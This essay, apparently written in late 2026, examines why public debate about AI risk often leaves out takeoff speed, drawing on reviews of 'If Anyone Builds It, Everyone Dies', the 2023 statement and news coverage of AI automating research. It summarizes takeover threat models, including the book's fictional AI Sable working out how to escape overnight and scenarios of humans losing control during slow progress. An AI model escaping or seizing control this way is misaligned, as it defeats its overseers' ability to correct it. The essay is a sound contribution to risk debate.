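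Yudkowsky has defended hard takeoff since 2008. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book for the general public that he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025, gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction, according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk.

Collier thinks this is a serious gap because the book's later chapters depend on the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, and that people rarely solve hard technical problems without learning from failure. Collier thinks this assumes a superintelligence will be so different from current AI that studying current AI can teach people almost nothing. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expects people to get more than one try.

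Yudkowsky told her that he did not think his arguments depended on fast takeoff. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended that view in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that the AI that takes over in the book's story cannot improve itself much until it has already won. Harms says the authors chose this deliberately to show that their case does not require an intelligence explosion.

Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover late. People might know a lot about spacecraft and still have only one chance to deflect it. Likewise, an AI that tries to take over and fails may teach researchers something, but they will still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. He accepts, though, that a long, slow period with weaker systems would help.

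In the comments, Collier stopped insisting that the book needed an intelligence explosion but still thought it needed a large jump. In the book's story, engineers let an AI called Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. Collier described Sable as waking up with a completely new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter disagreed that this was a jump, replying that Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models, that those models had probably had similar thoughts, and that Sable's strength comes from three technical advances that all seem plausible today.

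Buck Shlegeris liked the book more than Collier did, but he noticed a related gap. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he mostly agrees that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. But he expects the world to have changed by then. Powerful AI may have existed for years, and researchers will be much more used to AI systems causing unintended harm. The book barely covers this period, which Shlegeris thinks offers most of the opportunities to reduce the risk. He used to make an argument similar to the book's, before he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds.

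Harms is right that a slow takeoff would not make people safe. But the book's title claims that everyone will die, and Collier says she would have agreed that everyone might. To defend the title's claim, Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why ten years of practice on weaker systems would not be enough.

The gap also makes their policies harder to judge. They want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, although companies use tens of thousands for their largest training runs. Harms notes that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so the limit would affect hardly any households. Still, such a low limit makes the most sense if better algorithms could soon make a small number of chips dangerous. Collier thinks the proposal depends on that belief, while Harms denies that the book's argument does. A reader who does not know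 about the dispute over takeoff cannot easily judge how low the limit should be.

Reviewers for general magazines were harsher. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the book a mixture of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and terrible geopolitics. The reviewer especially doubted that nuclear powers would trust one another to bomb only countries that broke the rules on AI research. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains of "thought experiments, unexamined premises" and verbal tricks. Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, notes that the *New York Times* likened the book to Scientology while Tegmark called it the most important of the decade. Marcus thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

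*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), published in Lawfare, treated the argument for AI doom as incomplete rather than absurd. The most detailed discussion of takeoff took place on LessWrong, where many readers already knew the arguments. People new to the arguments could have learned the most from that discussion but were the least likely to see it.

### Why people who warn about AI leave speed out

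A less specific warning usually attracts more support. According to TechYes, the organizers of the 2023 statement kept it short to make it as broadly acceptable as possible. Even people who were not thinking about superintelligence signed it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, then explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". If the statement had mentioned a takeoff lasting months, many signatories would probably have wanted to change it or refused to sign.

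This explains the statement well but not the book, which did not have to satisfy 300 people. Harms gives a better explanation for the book, which is that the authors wanted to make their case with as few assumptions as possible. Suppose an argument has five independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

If the argument works without one of its premises, the chance rises to 41%. The omitted premise may also be the one readers find hardest to believe. Collier says the intelligence explosion is probably the most controversial idea among people who seriously worry about superintelligence.

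Leaving out a premise strengthens an argument only if the conclusion still follows from the others. Harms imagines Yudkowsky saying that current alignment research is useful but insufficient, and that even ten years of smooth progress would not be enough because the problem is too hard for our civilization. That may be true, but the argument then relies on a controversial claim about difficulty instead of one about speed.

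Some organizations also prefer a simple message. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should give it a grant instead of more prestigious groups. MIRI answered "moral clarity", which he contrasts with the uncertainty of most people in AI safety, including himself. A campaign based on moral clarity gains little from a long discussion of whether a hard takeoff would triple the danger.

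These are fairly good reasons for leaving speed out. A campaigner with two minutes on television should probably explain why AI could be dangerous before discussing the difference between a six-month takeoff and a six-year one. But a person who hears only the two-minute version may never learn that the worried experts disagree about speed, or that the policies they recommend depend on it.

### Why critics and journalists miss it

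People in a debate tend to answer the opponent who is easiest to answer. Mitchell dismissed the danger as science fiction, so Bengio and Tegmark could simply reply that nobody can be so sure about the future. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible and gave a reason to expect it to arrive safely, which was harder to answer. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests that the event would have been more interesting with a second skeptic who believed AGI could easily be made safe. Von Wendt thinks Mitchell's dismissiveness may even have helped LeCun by making him look moderate.

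Critics of the AI safety movement have to decide which version of the argument to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that there was "no standard argument to respond to" and chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This was a reasonable choice, since Yudkowsky is the movement's best-known figure. But the book contains only two sentences about fast takeoff to disagree with, so critics who rely on it for the case about AI risk can easily leave out the question too.

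Shlegeris thought most of the objections Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in their book were naive, and that the book leaves out most of the ones he sees from well-informed critics online. He was not sure this was a mistake, since the book is for beginners, who may well start with the naive objections.

Even specialists have trouble with the vocabulary. Luuk quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff, which lasts "minutes, hours, or days", alongside Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast of "weeks or less". Collier defines fast takeoff as progress that is both rapid and sharp, so her definition requires a jump as well as a short duration. Harms objected that continuous progress can be fast too, and used *AI 2027* as an example. In the version of her review that he quotes, Collier complains that the book never explains why to expect an "intelligence explosion", while the published version says "fast takeoff"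 instead. Collier said she had tried to distinguish these terms in several drafts before settling on the most extreme wording, which she later agreed was inaccurate. If an editor of specialist essays finds this difficult, a reporter with an afternoon to write about AI will probably avoid the subject or use the terms interchangeably.

Superintelligence also sounds like science fiction, and many readers know the intelligence explosion from novels. Smith begins his essay with his favorite science fiction writer, Vernor Vinge, who predicted that the explosion would happen between 2005 and 2030. In Vinge's stories, AI usually becomes godlike almost instantly once it reaches a certain level. A reader who takes this as the standard version could reasonably dismiss it without considering a two-year takeoff. An author's reputation can also attract attention. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins,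 2025) introduces Yudkowsky as someone who spent two decades influencing powerful people through blogging and fan fiction.

But this stigma affects the whole idea of an AI takeover, not just its speed. It may explain why some people refuse to discuss superintelligence, but not why those who do discuss it leave out takeoff. They might leave it out to avoid sounding strange, since an AI that improves itself overnight is one of the stranger parts of the scenario.

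Another explanation is that news mostly covers events that have already happened, such as a chatbot falsely accusing someone, whereas a takeoff is still a forecast. Mitchell argued at the Munk Debate that talk of existential threats draws attention away from real problems such as misinformation and bias. Covering only current harms could likewise draw attention away from existential threats. But incidents can give journalists a reason to write about the future. Olson's September 2026 Axios article on the paper by Hinton, Bengio and others also described tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, but they raised doubts about whether companies could control faster progress.

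Finally, outsiders have had little evidence to report. The Associated Press considered METR's findings significant partly because most details about AI and its risks come from the companies that make it. A reporter can interview people harmed by an AI system, but cannot measure how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic without the company's help. Even with METR's report, readers have to do "a lot of guesswork and assumption-making," as Smith puts it, because much of its data is not public.

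This last explanation fits the timing best. Journalists had something to write about once companies began to publish figures on the share of their own research that AI was doing.

### The autumn of 2026

Several of these obstacles weakened in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging slower AI development. The same month, Hinton, Bengio and 20 colleagues, including Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, released their paper on what might happen if AI automated AI research. All three had signed the 2023 sentence, which left out speed, but the new paper was largely about it. A group of 22 can agree on more than a group of over 300, and the smaller group also had much more evidence.

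*Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion* (Stan, 2026) describes some of that evidence. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Stan's definition of an intelligence explosion is close to the one specialists use, and it appeared in ordinary technology news.

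In the coverage, Olson also lists scarce computing power, the difficulty of automating some tasks, diminishing returns and slow training runs, any of which might prevent an explosion. Someone who read only that one article would have learned more about takeoff than someone who read the 2023 statement and watched the Munk Debate.

In November, newspapers reported METR's finding about Anthropic, and Christiano's warnings also received attention. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano had pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in about a month. Christiano admitted that few people shared his view that companies should stop improving their algorithms for now. Meanwhile, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, an idea that Good had introduced in an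 academic paper in 1965.

Public debate in late 2026 therefore does not ignore self-improvement. The people Smith hears discussing it in San Francisco are an unusual group, and a factory worker in Ohio may never have heard of it. But newspapers and politicians have begun to discuss it too, whereas the best-known warning of 2023 did not mention it.

### What the new attention still leaves out

Most of this discussion is about whether AI will soon be able to improve itself. Naam and Patel disagree about that, and both give reasons that are also relevant to how fast progress would be. But news stories and political proposals tend to report only the date. Constantin's article, for example, gives Christiano's estimate of the chance of superintelligence within a year, a single figure that depends on both when AI automates research and how fast progress is after that.

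The figures that do describe speed are incomplete. Olson reports a scenario in which a year of advances happens in a matter of weeks. If "weeks" means four, AI progress would be 13 times as fast as before. Four weeks at that pace would be a shock but might be manageable, while three years would bring 39 years of progress. Readers also need to know how long the fast period might last, which the phrase leaves out.

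News articles also make it easy to assume only two outcomes are possible. Either an intelligence explosion happens and governments have almost no time to respond, or diminishing returns and a shortage of chips prevent one. Olson's article ends by warning that there will be little time to adjust if the explosion comes, but it does not discuss what would happen if AI took over research gradually and kept improving for twenty years without exploding. A reader could easily conclude that the danger is over if there is no explosion, although people might still lose control of AI during a soft takeoff.

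There are exceptions. Smith asks in his essay's title whether an intelligence explosion really matters, and Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed what to do whether or not one happens. Their audiences probably include many people who follow AI closely. A politician preparing for a vote is more likely to hear that self-improvement is dangerous and ask whether to ban it.

Casar's proposal shows why the missing questions matter. If governments could enforce it, a ban on recursive self-improvement would address the main cause of a hard takeoff, but it would also stop self-improvement too slow to cause an explosion. People who expect a hard takeoff might accept that, while those who expect slow and safe progress would mainly see a delay to new medicines. The ban would not stop a company from replacing its managers with a human-designed AI system, or a government from letting the same system decide which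 citizens receive benefits. If the greater danger comes from thousands of decisions like these over twenty years, most of the problem would remain even if Congress passed the ban.
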